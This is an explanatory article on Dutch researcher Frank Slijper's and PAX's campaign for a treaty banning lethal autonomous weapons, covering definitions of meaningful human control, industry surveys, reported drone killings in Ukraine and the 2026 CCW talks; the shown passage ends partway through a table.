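# Frank Slijper's advocacy for a treaty on autonomous weapons

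## Who Frank Slijper is and what he wants a treaty to secure

Frank Slijper, a Dutch researcher on the arms trade at the peace organisation PAX, wants states to adopt binding law that keeps meaningful human control over the use of force. It would ban weapons that, once switched on, find and attack targets without a person meaningfully controlling either step. PAX calls them lethal autonomous weapons or, in its campaigning, killer robots.

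He set out the demand in November 2017, in the week that governments opened their first formal UN talks on the subject. In *Where to draw the line* (2017), Slijper wrote that weapons were moving gradually from simple automation towards full autonomy, and that it was therefore "imperative that states draw a clear line" to guarantee human control. In *Slippery Slope* (2019), he urged governments to make new legislation and again called for a ban on the weapons before armies field them. He writes both in the name of PAX, often using the phrase "PAX believes", so they give the organisation's position and only indirectly his own.

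He speaks more freely in interviews. Early in 2020 he told the Finnish newspaper Kansan Uutiset, in *Kun algoritmi tulee ja tappaa*, that there would be no treaty by 2021, the date campaigners had been aiming for. He added that treaties on chemical weapons, cluster munitions and landmines had also taken time, but states eventually made them. Diplomats call this kind of treaty a legally binding instrument. It obliges the states that join it, whereas a government can endorse a declaration or a set of principles without taking on any legal duty.

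### From the arms trade to autonomous weapons

Before working on autonomous weapons, Slijper researched who makes, buys and pays for arms. Around 2013, according to his openDemocracy author profile, *Frank Slijper*, he was a senior researcher at Campagne tegen Wapenhandel, the Dutch campaign against the arms trade, and a research associate of the Transnational Institute. In April 2013 he published a study of military spending and the crisis in the EU. By late 2017 he was writing for PAX.

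Slijper is Project Leader Arms Trade at PAX, according to the organisation's *Arms Trade* page, which dates from 2024 or later. An undated Dutch profile, OneWorld's *Frank Slijper*, gives the same post and puts his experience at 25 years, including lobbying national governments, the EU and the UN for PAX. He was still publishing with PAX in April 2026, when *Invested in War* (Gerritse, Slijper and Muñoz, 2026) examined which of the largest European institutional investors put money into arms companies with controversial customers.

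PAX has belonged since 2003 to Control Arms, the coalition that pressed for the Arms Trade Treaty. The treaty entered into force in 2014 and had 115 member states ten years later. But PAX complains that compliance with arms-control rules is poor. It says that governments often put economic and foreign-policy interests ahead of human rights, and that exports to controversial destinations continue. Slijper's own field therefore gives some reason to think that campaigners can win a binding treaty, but also to doubt that states would reliably comply with it.

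Slijper studied autonomous weapons the way he had studied the arms trade. For nearly every weapon in the 2017 report, he noted what it is, who makes it, what the maker claims about its automation, and who has bought it. PAX hired Armament Research Services, a technical intelligence consultancy, to review the report's technical basis, but Slijper is the sole author.

In 2019 PAX began a series of four reports on the groups that might contribute to lethal autonomous weapons: states, technology companies, arms producers, and universities and research institutes. Slijper worked on at least three of them.

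*State of AI* (Slijper, Beck and Kayser, 2019) surveys military AI in the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and South Korea. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, described Daan Kayser as the lead author in its summary, but PAX's colophon lists Slijper first, then Alice Beck, then Kayser, which is not alphabetical order. It is safest to treat the report as a joint work and not to read any one sentence in it as Slijper's personal view.

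The news agency AFP named Slijper as lead author of *Don't be evil?*, a report on technology companies, in a story that The Times of Israel ran as *Amazon, Microsoft, Intel ‘putting world at risk of killer AI’*. He also spoke publicly for the report, asking why Microsoft and Amazon did not deny that they were developing autonomous weapons. He alone wrote *Slippery Slope*, a report on the arms industry. For that report, PAX asked 50 arms producers whether they were researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons or key components of them, and whether they had a policy to keep their work from contributing to such weapons.

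### PAX and the coalition

PAX first wrote about autonomous weapons in 2011, according to its web page *Killer Robots*. In 2013 it set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with other non-governmental organisations, and it has taken part in the UN talks in Geneva since 2014. PAX, rather than Slijper, is a co-founder of the campaign. He was at Campagne tegen Wapenhandel around that time and may not yet have worked for PAX.

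The coalition's membership more than doubled between 2019 and 2025. In November 2019 Slijper counted 129 civil society organisations in 60 countries. In May 2025 Stop Killer Robots (2025), as the coalition is now called, told a UN meeting in New York that it represented over 270 organisations in over 70 countries. These figures don't measure support among governments, which are the only parties that can conclude a treaty.

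Kayser, rather than Slijper, has led PAX's work on autonomous weapons, under the title of project leader autonomous weapons. PAX named Kayser as the contact for questions about the 2019 series, including the volume that Slijper wrote alone. Kayser also put the demand for a treaty in diplomatic language that year, saying in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that PAX wanted states to develop "a legally binding instrument" as soon as possible. PAX returned to the subject at length in *Increasing complexity*, where Kayser and Pletsch (2023) discussed the legal and moral implications and thanked Slijper for his input.

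Other colleagues have also contributed to this work. Miriam Struyk, whose advice Slijper acknowledged in 2017, co-wrote a 2014 PAX publication that set out eight objections to killer robots. Maaike Beenes (2019) presented the findings on the arms industry to newspaper readers in *The Slippery Slope to Autonomous Killing Machines*. Roos Boer has delivered the coalition's statement at the Geneva talks, according to PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death*. Slijper's particular contribution has been evidence about what individual companies are building and what they are prepared to promise about it.

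### Automated, autonomous and under human control

Slijper's demand depends on a few terms, and in 2017 he remarked that the vocabulary had not kept pace with the technology. States had not agreed on any formal definitions. His own definitions start from what specialists call a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting a target and applying force to it. He is much less concerned with other functions, and accepted in 2019 that military use of AI for take-off and landing, navigation or refuelling is not necessarily a problem. The ban he wants would not cover a drone that flies itself to the front and then waits for orders.

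Slijper uses *automated* for weapons that may rely heavily on software but leave a person in meaningful control of the critical functions, which he also calls keeping a "man-in-the-loop". *Autonomous* implies that the system acts independently. In his definition for PAX, lethal autonomous weapons can, once activated, use sensors or artificial intelligence to operate without meaningful human control over the critical functions. He warned that manufacturers mix up the labels, with some advertising automated weapons as "autonomous" and others doing the reverse.

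Many people now use "autonomous" more broadly, for any weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. PAX has adopted this usage and wants states to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. A weapon can then be autonomous without being a killer robot if the people who deploy it keep enough control by other means, so the distinction depends on what counts as "meaningful" control.

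The campaign holds that meaningful human control requires a person to understand, decide on and be answerable for each use of force. PAX said in November 2017 that this control must cover both selecting the target and deciding whether to fire. Slijper's report of the same month contains no test for it. He set no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of weapons per operator, and he declined to draw conclusions about how much control people had over the weapons he described. A remark from 2019 gives a better idea of what he means. The British company BAE Systems had told PAX that there needs to be "human input" over the use of force, and Slijper objected that "input" suggests a more distant and limited role than "control".

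In a hypothetical case, an army buys a small drone that carries an explosive charge, circles over a road and compares what its camera picks up with stored images of military trucks. When it finds a match, it marks the vehicle on a screen and waits. It attacks only if the operator, after checking that the vehicle is not a farmer's lorry, presses a key. In Slijper's terms the drone is automated, however sophisticated its software, because a person decides on both the target and the attack.

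Now the army changes one setting, so that the drone marks the vehicle and dives after fifteen seconds unless the operator calls it off. The operator is still watching, but a moment's inattention is enough for an attack to go ahead. An operator with one drone and a clear picture may still be making a real decision, but not one who has twenty drones to watch or a screen that freezes.

Finally, the army switches off the radio link so the enemy cannot jam it. The drone then attacks whatever matches its images, and the operator finds out what it attacked only afterwards, if at all. Slijper and PAX want states to ban this kind of weapon.

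The aircraft, the camera and the charge are the same throughout, so a list of banned models would not capture the difference. Weapons whose operator can only abort an attack are the hardest to classify. Slijper used the term "man-in-the-loop" for the Israeli Harop, whose maker advertised the ability to call off an attack. A treaty that accepted the power to abort as enough control would leave most weapons with a working radio link unrestricted, while one that required a person to approve every target would restrict considerably more. PAX insists on control over both target selection and firing, which suggests the stricter reading. Even approval can become a formality, because an operator who has to clear a hundred trucks an hour will soon press the key without looking.

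### The law of war and the Geneva convention

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, already governs all of these drones. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and, as Beenes explains, to assess for each attack whether the civilian harm would be proportional to the expected military advantage. Both judgements depend heavily on context, which Beenes thinks algorithms handle badly.

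In 2017 Slijper put the legal point more cautiously, asking whether these weapons can comply with the law and who is responsible if something goes wrong. PAX found that year that some European governments thought existing law was sufficient, a view it called unwise. PAX's main objection, as Slijper states it, is ethical: "a machine should never make life-or-death decisions". A drone that could tell an army truck from a farmer's lorry better than any soldier would partly address the legal concern, but not this objection. The treaty he and PAX want would require human control however accurate the machine is.

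Governments have discussed the idea mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which seeks to prohibit or restrict weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects, according to Swissinfo's *‘We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons’*. Its member states put autonomous weapons on their agenda in 2013, held informal expert meetings in Geneva from 2014 to 2016, and then agreed to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) for more formal talks. By Slijper's count, 78 states had spoken on the subject by then, and 19 of them had called for a ban. The group first met in November 2017. PAX reported that the UN had planned two weeks of talks that year but cut them to one because some members were behind with their dues.

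## His argument that weapons will lose human control unless law sets a limit

Slijper first argues on moral grounds that a machine should never decide whether a person lives or dies. He then predicts that humans will lose control of weapons because weapons gain autonomy in small steps, and no single step looks like the moment to stop. He argues that arms producers are already taking these steps and that voluntary promises will not restrain them once competition begins, so states must set a limit in law. Slijper does not lay out the argument step by step, but its premises appear throughout his 2017 report and *Slippery Slope*, along with a security argument that cheap autonomous weapons would spread widely and make it easier to start a war.

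Someone could reject the moral claim and still want a treaty for security, or might accept the claim but think that armies will hold back without a treaty.

### Whether a machine may decide to kill

Slijper bases his moral claim on human dignity. Writing for PAX, he says that letting a machine decide about life and death "outsources morality in an unacceptable way". He does not argue for this principle further.

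An obvious objection to a ban is that machines might spare more civilians than soldiers do. According to Slijper and colleagues, the United States told the Geneva talks in April 2018 that autonomy and machine learning could help armies distinguish civilians from combatants and judge proportionality. A year later, the Pentagon's general counsel presented military AI to Silicon Valley as a way to make weapons more precise and more ethical, according to C4ISRNET's *We are on the verge of a no-win AI arms race*, an interview with Slijper. If the Americans are right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths, and anyone who defends it on grounds of dignity has to accept those deaths.

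Slijper compared a missile that hits its target five minutes after launch with a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and might stay up for two days before it selects a target. During that time, civilians may arrive and the weapon may fail to recognise them. He told C4ISRNET that this longer delay makes human control insufficient under the law of war.

Slijper draws a sharper contrast between loitering munitions and missiles than his own evidence supports. Of the loitering munitions he describes in detail, the Harpy flies the longest, at nine hours, and several others fly for half an hour or less. Some missiles also search for targets. His *Slippery Slope* cites the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) on the Dual-Mode Brimstone, which flies to an assigned area and looks there for anything matching a predefined type of target. Still, he has identified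 something a treaty could limit, because the longer a weapon searches and the wider the area, the less the person who launched it can know about what it will hit.

This does not settle whether soldiers would do better, and neither side compared civilian deaths to support its statement. The dispute was still unresolved in August 2026, when El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) reported that the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons with no human involved, while some experts consider them safer.

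### How far his examples show a slope

According to Slijper, armies take each step towards autonomy to react faster than the enemy, expose fewer troops and keep fighting where remote control is impossible. BAE Systems designed its experimental Taranis aircraft to fly to a chosen area, identify a threat there and send the data back for a person to approve the attack. Slijper argues that going from identifying targets without a human decision to destroying them is a small step that existing technology would allow. Lockheed Martin has promoted "dialable autonomy", which lets the operator choose how much the aircraft decides.

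Four of the weapons in his reports show how differently people and machines can divide the work.

| Weapon | What a person does | What the weapon can do | Maximum flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Israel) | Launches it towards an area | Detects and attacks radar emitters unaided | 9 hours |
| Harop (Israel) | Stays "in the loop" and can abort | Attacks identified targets | 6 hours |
| Patriot (United States) | Sets the mode: manual, semi-automatic or automatic | In automatic mode, engages incoming missiles and aircraft | Under 3.5 minutes |
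| Kargu (Turkey) | Enters target coordinates | Flies to them and attacks | 30 minutes |

The Harpy is the hardest case for his argument. Once launched, it finds and attacks radars without human help, and China bought it in the 1990s. If it lacks meaningful human control, armies crossed the line decades before Slijper warned, in a 2019 PAX statement, that "we are dangerously close to crossing the line". If it is under enough human control, it must be because its makers restricted it to radars, and a treaty could then permit other weapons that choose their own targets within a narrow military category. Slijper does not say which view he takes.

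Human control has not declined steadily across the Israeli weapons either. The Harop, also called Harpy 2, gives its operator more control than the Harpy does. Israel Aerospace Industries then combined features of both in the Mini Harpy. The company promises that the operator can stop an attack at any stage, but also advertises that the weapon destroys a target within seconds of the target appearing, which leaves the operator little time to intervene.

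The Patriot air-defence system supports the idea of a continuum, because a setting determines whether it is under close human control or almost none. Another objection is that armies have long accepted automatic defences. The US Army has had the Patriot since 1984, and South Korea has pointed to the benefits of defensive autonomous weapons in the UN talks. Slijper concedes that some of the systems he lists have been in use for years "without causing major legal or ethical issues". He is concerned that more autonomy could take away the control people still have over them. But the Patriot can also shoot down aircraft with people on board, so a treaty that allowed its automatic mode would make an exception to the rule that machines never decide on life and death. That exception might be defensible for a weapon that protects a fixed place and has minutes to react, but Slijper does not develop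 an argument for it.

The evidence on the Kargu is less clear than the publicity around it. Its maker, the state-owned company STM, says that it can attack autonomously once someone enters the target's coordinates. That person chooses a place, but not necessarily the people or vehicles there. In 2019 PAX announced that the Kargu could select targets by facial recognition. In the report, Slijper wrote more carefully that STM was using AI to develop the drone's capabilities, including facial recognition.

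These examples show widely different degrees of human control, but not control steadily shrinking.

### Whether "meaningful human control" is too vague

The treaty's wording has to mark the boundary, because a list of banned models would not. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that "meaningful" is too vague to do this. Some supporters of a total ban take meaningful control to require a hand on the trigger. Others would extend it to an engineer who programs the targeting during development, with the weapon making individual decisions in battle. An operator may also have a switch to stop the weapon but never use it.

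Holland Michel prefers "mindful" human control, under which the operator must be present, conscious and undistracted. The weapon's interface might require the operator to check other sources for signs of civilians near a target before approving an attack. After an incident, investigators could ask whether the operator had paid attention or had trusted the machine uncritically.

The criticism applies to Slijper's work, since he offers no test for meaningful control. In 2019, Slijper and colleagues complained that a Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them, but their own phrase could be criticized for the same reason. Vagueness alone need not disqualify a legal standard, since the law of war already relies on proportionality, which commanders have to judge case by case. The greater danger is that governments would agree to the same wording but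 interpret it in opposite ways.

"Mindful" would not remove that danger, because a state of mind is harder to verify than a radio link or a time limit on searching. Holland Michel also holds that nobody can rush a mindful act, a standard that a crew with three minutes to stop a missile could hardly meet. He accepts that it may be too late to replace the established term and suggests using mindfulness to judge whether control is meaningful.

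### What states and companies are building

Slijper relies on PAX's surveys of governments and industry to show that weapons are becoming more autonomous. In *State of AI*, he and his colleagues found that all seven countries they studied had made AI part of their military strategy, and that autonomy in weapons was increasing in every one. Only the United States had an official policy on lethal autonomous weapons, and only France considered ethics in its national AI strategy. Slijper told C4ISRNET that he could not think of a state missing from the report, but six months later he opened *Slippery Slope* with a weapon from Turkey, which was not among the seven.

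In that report, Slijper writes that the producers and types of loitering munitions had multiplied over ten years, and that production had spread far beyond the few countries, chiefly Israel, that used to make them. He names manufacturers in Poland, Russia, China, Taiwan and Australia, among other places. His evidence that the weapons were spreading is good, but it is weaker on how they work because much of it comes from company websites and the military press. Producers had long used "autonomous" as a selling point, but once the public debate began, many started to mention a "human in the loop" instead, which may reflect a change in marketing. Slijper recognises the problem and, as in 2017, draws no conclusions about actual levels of autonomy.

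### What companies promise

Slijper also chose 50 arms producers to survey. He started with companies that both SIPRI and the trade publication Defense News ranked among the world's 20 largest. He then added companies lower down the two lists that were active in unmanned systems and increasingly autonomous weapons, and about a dozen smaller specialists. PAX asked all 50 about any work they did on lethal autonomous weapons and any policy they had against contributing to them.

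Eleven companies responded, and eight of them answered the questions. PAX rated four companies as "best practice", 16 as "medium concern" and 30 as "high concern". The best-practice companies were Leonardo of Italy, Milrem of Estonia, QinetiQ of Britain and the French vehicle maker Arquus, a Volvo subsidiary. QinetiQ's policy prohibits developing any system that can fire a weapon without human intervention. Milrem said that only the movement of its ground vehicles was autonomous. The high-concern group included Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Raytheon.

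The ratings measure openness at least as much as conduct. A company that worked on relevant technology and gave no meaningful reply went into the top category of concern, even without evidence that it was building a weapon beyond human control. One of the 30, the Chinese state company CASC, may never have received the questions. Slijper reports in an endnote that e-mails to its only public address bounced and that its website had no contact form.

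The answers that arrived are hard to compare. The survey used PAX's definition, so a company that counted an abort button as meaningful control could truthfully say that it made no lethal autonomous weapons. Leonardo earned its "best practice" rating with a policy that also accepts a human "on the loop", someone who supervises the weapon and can step in. BAE Systems missed that rating after its remark about human "input". But Slijper also records that in 2018 BAE told a German campaign group that a human should always be in the loop for decisions on lethal force, which is stricter on paper than Leonardo's position.

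For *Don't be evil?*, PAX asked 50 technology companies in 12 countries similar questions. It rated seven as best practice, 22 as medium concern and 21, including Amazon and Microsoft, as high concern. These figures come from Clingendael Spectator's *Don't Be Evil*, an opinion article that gives PAX's view and is probably by Kayser rather than Slijper. The article also describes the DroneBullet, a small Canadian drone that identifies and rams other drones. With a different library of target images, the same software might attack something else, and the manufacturer was already working on a version with a warhead.

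These surveys show that few companies had made clear promises in 2019, and Google's experience shows the limits of such promises. In 2018, after its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage. It then published principles against designing AI for weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* reports that Google was one of the seven companies with the best rating. But its withdrawal did not bind other companies, and Amazon, Microsoft and the AI company Clarifai kept working on Maven, according to Slijper and colleagues. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles.

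Some manufacturers also want a law. In 2019 the German industry federation BDI called for a binding ban on weapons that leave the final decision to attack people to a machine. Unlike a company policy, a treaty would apply to competitors in every state that joined it, though not to those in states that stayed out. Slijper argued in the interview with C4ISRNET that other arms treaties had created a stigma that affected even governments that did not cooperate.

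### Cheap weapons and the threshold for war

In *Slippery Slope*, Slijper makes a security argument that does not depend on whether machines may decide to kill. He warns that autonomous weapons could allow untraceable attacks at little risk to the attacker. Combat run by algorithms might also move too fast for people to respond, so that a clash escalates before anyone intervenes. Unlike nuclear weapons, these weapons need no rare raw materials, so they could reach many states as well as terrorists and warlords.

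Part of this argument also applies to remote-controlled drones, which keep their operators out of danger too. A treaty that required human control would leave that temptation in place. Autonomy also makes larger attacks possible. Slijper cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a few people could launch an almost unlimited number of weapons if the weapons did not need individual supervision.

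The prices in the report suggest this was plausible for small weapons, though not for all of them. The Australian company DefendTex hoped to make its Drone 40 for about $500 each, with a human still approving attacks. Poland bought 1,000 Warmate loitering munitions for an estimated $28 million, or $28,000 each. Taiwan planned to spend around $2.5 billion to develop and build 104 Chien Hsiang munitions, or about $24 million each.

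### The forecast and the reported killings in Ukraine

In 2019 PAX believed that people still controlled the weapons then in use. East-West Digital News' *AI arms race is starting* quoted PAX's *State of AI* as saying, "Right now, there is control over these weapon systems." *State of AI* added that keeping control would require clear international rules, which states have not agreed on. In 2026 journalists reported two attacks in Ukraine in which autonomous drones had killed people.

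New Scientist published the first account on 10 June 2026. A senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry had told the magazine about a test two years earlier of drones set to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The source, drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the ten drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut. If the account is accurate, software selected whom to kill within an area people had chosen, which is what Slijper wants states to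 ban. But the account relies heavily on a drone maker's word, given two years after the test.

The evidence for the second attack is stronger. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the New York Times reported the case in August, drawing on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage. Ruberry writes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) that the drone used an Nvidia minicomputer that is not sold in Russia but is available from resellers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drone had been programmed to destroy propane tanks at the station. It flew without a link to its operators, failed to clear a building and exploded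 near people who were sheltering.

People had chosen both the station and the kind of object this drone would hit, although headlines called it fully autonomous. The three civilians seem to have died because the drone crashed on the way, not because its software selected them. Requiring a person to choose the target might not have saved them, but requiring that the operator be able to see and stop the attack might have. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the case also shows how hard it would be to hold anyone criminally liable, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

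Both reports fit Slijper's forecast in important respects. In 2019 he warned that a weapon might not recognise civilians who appeared, and that planners wanted weapons for battles in which communications fail. The earliest reported killing came about five years after he wrote that the line was close, and there was still no treaty. He was less accurate about where to look, because his survey of arms producers concentrated on large, established companies. The first report comes from a wartime drone maker, and the Russian drone in the second ran on a commercial computer. *Don't be evil?*, which raised concerns about civilian technology, came closer to the second case.

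Kokhanovskyy has since been building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that still requires a human at the last step, at least "for now", according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The reports therefore do not show a consistent move toward less human control.

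## What the treaty should say and whether the Geneva talks can produce it

Slijper's 2017 and 2019 reports called for a pre-emptive ban, but PAX now asks states to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Kayser and Pletsch report that 55 states supported a joint statement in the CCW in 2023 that similarly favoured combining prohibitions with regulation.

The change is partly due to a different definition. Slijper could ask states to ban all lethal autonomous weapons because his definition left out any weapon under meaningful human control. Kayser and Pletsch use the broader definition, which includes Goalkeeper and Phalanx, automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles and have been in service for years. They think these guns raise far fewer concerns than newer weapons because the guns stay in one place with their users nearby and fire only at simple targets in the sky.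 A ban on all weapons under the broader definition would outlaw these guns too.

The 2023 formula also relaxes PAX's 2017 demand for human control over both target selection and firing. A person no longer has to approve each attack and can keep control by restricting what the weapon may attack, where and when.

### The elements of a treaty

Kayser and Pletsch offer their treaty elements as commentary on discussions within PAX and the campaign, not as a draft treaty. The first is a general duty to use autonomous weapons only under meaningful human control. This means the user must be able to predict what an attack will do to the target and its surroundings, because otherwise nobody can judge whether it is lawful or morally acceptable. The user must also be able to explain afterwards what happened, which is necessary for holding anyone accountable.

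The rules on use follow from this duty. Users must know what will trigger the weapon, but they need not understand its inner workings, just as a driver need not understand the engine. They must also know the place where they are sending it, including whether civilians, civilian buildings or enemy units are there. And they must be able to limit how long it operates, the area it covers and the types of target it attacks. Kayser and Pletsch use "user" to mean everyone involved in the decision, from intelligence officers and legal advisers to commanders and operators.

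The treaty would prohibit any weapon that makes this understanding or these limits impossible. It would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Kayser and Pletsch argue that it violates human dignity to attack people because they match a simplified profile, and that biased software could put marginalised groups at greater risk. They add that a person's legal status can change with conduct and context. For example, a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, but a sensor may not detect the surrender.

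These elements would settle some of the cases that Slijper left open. The drones that reportedly killed anyone they found near Bakhmut would be illegal, as would a Kargu that picked out people by their faces. The Harpy attacks radars, so it could remain legal if its users limited its search tightly enough, although a nine-hour search over a wide area would be hard to justify.

The formula may also permit weapons that Slijper's earlier terms would have banned. Suppose an army sends a drone with no radio link to attack military trucks. It limits the drone to 20 minutes over three kilometres of road, after checking that no civilian trucks are there. Nobody approves the individual attack, so the drone should be illegal by the 2017 standard. It might be legal by the 2023 standard, because the user can foresee roughly what it will hit. The user could not foresee this if the drone had six hours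 to search a whole district.

But trucks have drivers, and the wording of the prohibition doesn't make clear whether it protects them. If "targeting people" covers only weapons that look for human bodies or faces, software could still kill the driver of a truck that no person had selected as a target. That is hard to reconcile with Slijper's principle that machines should never make life-or-death decisions. If the phrase covers every target with people inside, the treaty would rule out most autonomous attacks on vehicles and the Patriot's automatic fire at crewed aircraft.

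Governments have accepted something close to the rules on use, but not the prohibitions. The GGE, then under a Dutch chair, adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described it as an agreement among all 128 parties on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞 based on the conference papers, gives the details. States should keep the weapons under responsible human command, set appropriate limits on target types, duration and area, and make it possible to deactivate the weapons where feasible. They should also guard against users trusting the machine too much, and they cannot transfer responsibility to the machine.

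The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that the group had only restated general principles of humanitarian law. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave in ways users cannot predict. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but did not make it into the final text.

### Consensus and Slijper's doubts in 2020

The CCW is a framework to which states add protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The GGE prepares recommendations, and the parties decide at an annual meeting or a review conference whether to act on them. Both the GGE and the parties work by consensus, so a proposal fails if any state objects.

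A state that dislikes a proposal can therefore object to the mandate, the agenda or individual words, as well as reject the final treaty. The other states must then accept weaker language or end up with no agreement. Sometimes there is hardly any debate. The annual meeting that set the dates for the 2026 talks lasted 31 minutes, and delegations skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter that follows the convention.

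Early in 2020, Slijper told Kansan Uutiset that the talks were at a crossroads. Governments understood the issue much better than before, he said, and many thought some regulation was necessary. But a group of industrially advanced states, including the United States, Russia, Israel, Australia and Britain, was trying to do as little as possible, and a single country could stop progress.

Slijper thought China had shown the most willingness to cooperate of the UN Security Council's permanent members. China said it wanted a treaty, but one that allowed research and development. Such a treaty would let states perfect weapons they had promised not to use, and would not stop the gradual development that worried Slijper in his reports.

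With a treaty by 2021 already out of reach, he expected that campaigners would at some point have to choose between continuing in the CCW and looking for another route, either elsewhere in the UN system or outside it, as states had done with landmines. He did not say which he preferred or how long they should wait.

Slijper made these remarks to a journalist and is not known to have made a statement to the GGE. His PAX colleague Roos Boer has delivered the campaign's statement there.

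States can get around a veto in several ways. A majority of the CCW's parties, at least 65 states, can call a conference to negotiate a protocol under Article 8 of the convention. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes this route. It would overcome a refusal to start negotiations, but the conference could still deadlock if it also worked by consensus. The UN General Assembly can decide by majority vote. Slijper knew a precedent from his own field. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, and the Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later. Finally, willing governments can negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster-munition treaty of 2008.

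### A treaty without the major powers

A treaty that leaves out the United States, Russia and China would bind mainly states that are less likely to build the most advanced autonomous weapons. 日本時事新聞 objects that if North Korea, Russia, China and the United States stayed out, Japan would take on obligations while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated. The Japanese government argued in 2024 that countries with advanced technology needed to take part, and that "effective rules" were preferable to legally binding ones.

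Supporters of a treaty reply that the landmine and cluster-munition treaties changed behaviour even though the United States, Russia and China joined neither. States that joined had to give up the weapons and destroy their stocks. Slijper has argued that arms treaties also create a stigma that affects governments outside them. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise influence what manufacturers in member states are willing to build and what their customers can buy.

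Both treaties have also shown the limits of stigma. Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in the war that began in 2022. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states joined the landmine treaty in safer times, but have left it because they see a threat from Russia and think they might need the weapons.

Autonomous weapons would probably be a harder case. Inspectors can count landmines and watch a government destroy them, but a software update or a changed setting may be enough to remove human control from a drone. A government that suspected its enemy of cheating would find it difficult to prove and might be tempted to cheat too. A treaty among willing states could still restrain their armies and industries, but Slijper's hope of preventing an arms race depends much more on the states that are likely to stay out.

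Keeping the talks in the CCW would not solve this problem either. Consensus gives the major powers control over the treaty's text, but a state can agree to the text and then decline to join. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before armies used it, had 111 parties in May 2026, out of 128 states in the convention.

### Whether existing law is enough

In a working paper of 4 November 2026, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on autonomous weapons, and repeated its claim that autonomy could help protect civilians. Instead of a treaty, it preferred a non-binding document, which states could apply at once and revise as technology and military practice changed.

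Existing law already covers autonomous weapons, but people have to apply it, and the weapons can deprive them of the knowledge they need. Users "likely will not know who or what will be struck", or when and where, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Commanders who don't know this cannot assess whether the harm to civilians would be excessive.

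American officials could respond that launching a weapon so blindly is already illegal. But under existing law each army largely decides for itself how much uncertainty to accept, and it may accept more when it needs the weapon. A treaty could require every member to limit how long and how widely a weapon searches, and could ban weapons that can't be limited this way. That would give investigators something more definite to check after an attack.

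PAX's treaty elements only partly deliver this. They set no maximum flight time or search area, and they rely on meaningful human control, a concept critics have already attacked for its vagueness. Kayser and Pletsch want general rules so that the treaty can also cover unforeseen technology. This answers the American worry about revising a treaty, but the more general the rules are, the more they resemble existing law.

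The proposed ban on targeting people would go beyond the existing law of war, which allows soldiers to attack enemy soldiers and does not require a human to select each one. Slijper and PAX object to machines that target people, however accurate the machines are, so existing law is insufficient for them even if every army obeys it. Governments that reject this moral objection have little reason to agree to the ban.

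### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations had grown by the time the CCW's parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference. In September 2025, 42 states told the GGE that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft text (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). On 22 October 2026, a group of 50 led by Ireland called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The group included France, Germany and Italy, but Britain did not back the call.

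A week later the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

During the conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) quotes a Swissinfo article reporting that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiations. Kayser and Pletsch had already put the number of states in favour of a binding instrument at about 100 in 2023. The counts may not cover the same group of countries, but they do not suggest that many new governments came to support a treaty in those three years. More of them were, however, pressing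 to start negotiations.

States arrived with very different ideas of what the GGE should do next. The table compares the main proposals with the mandate the states adopted, as 日本時事新聞 reports them.

| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
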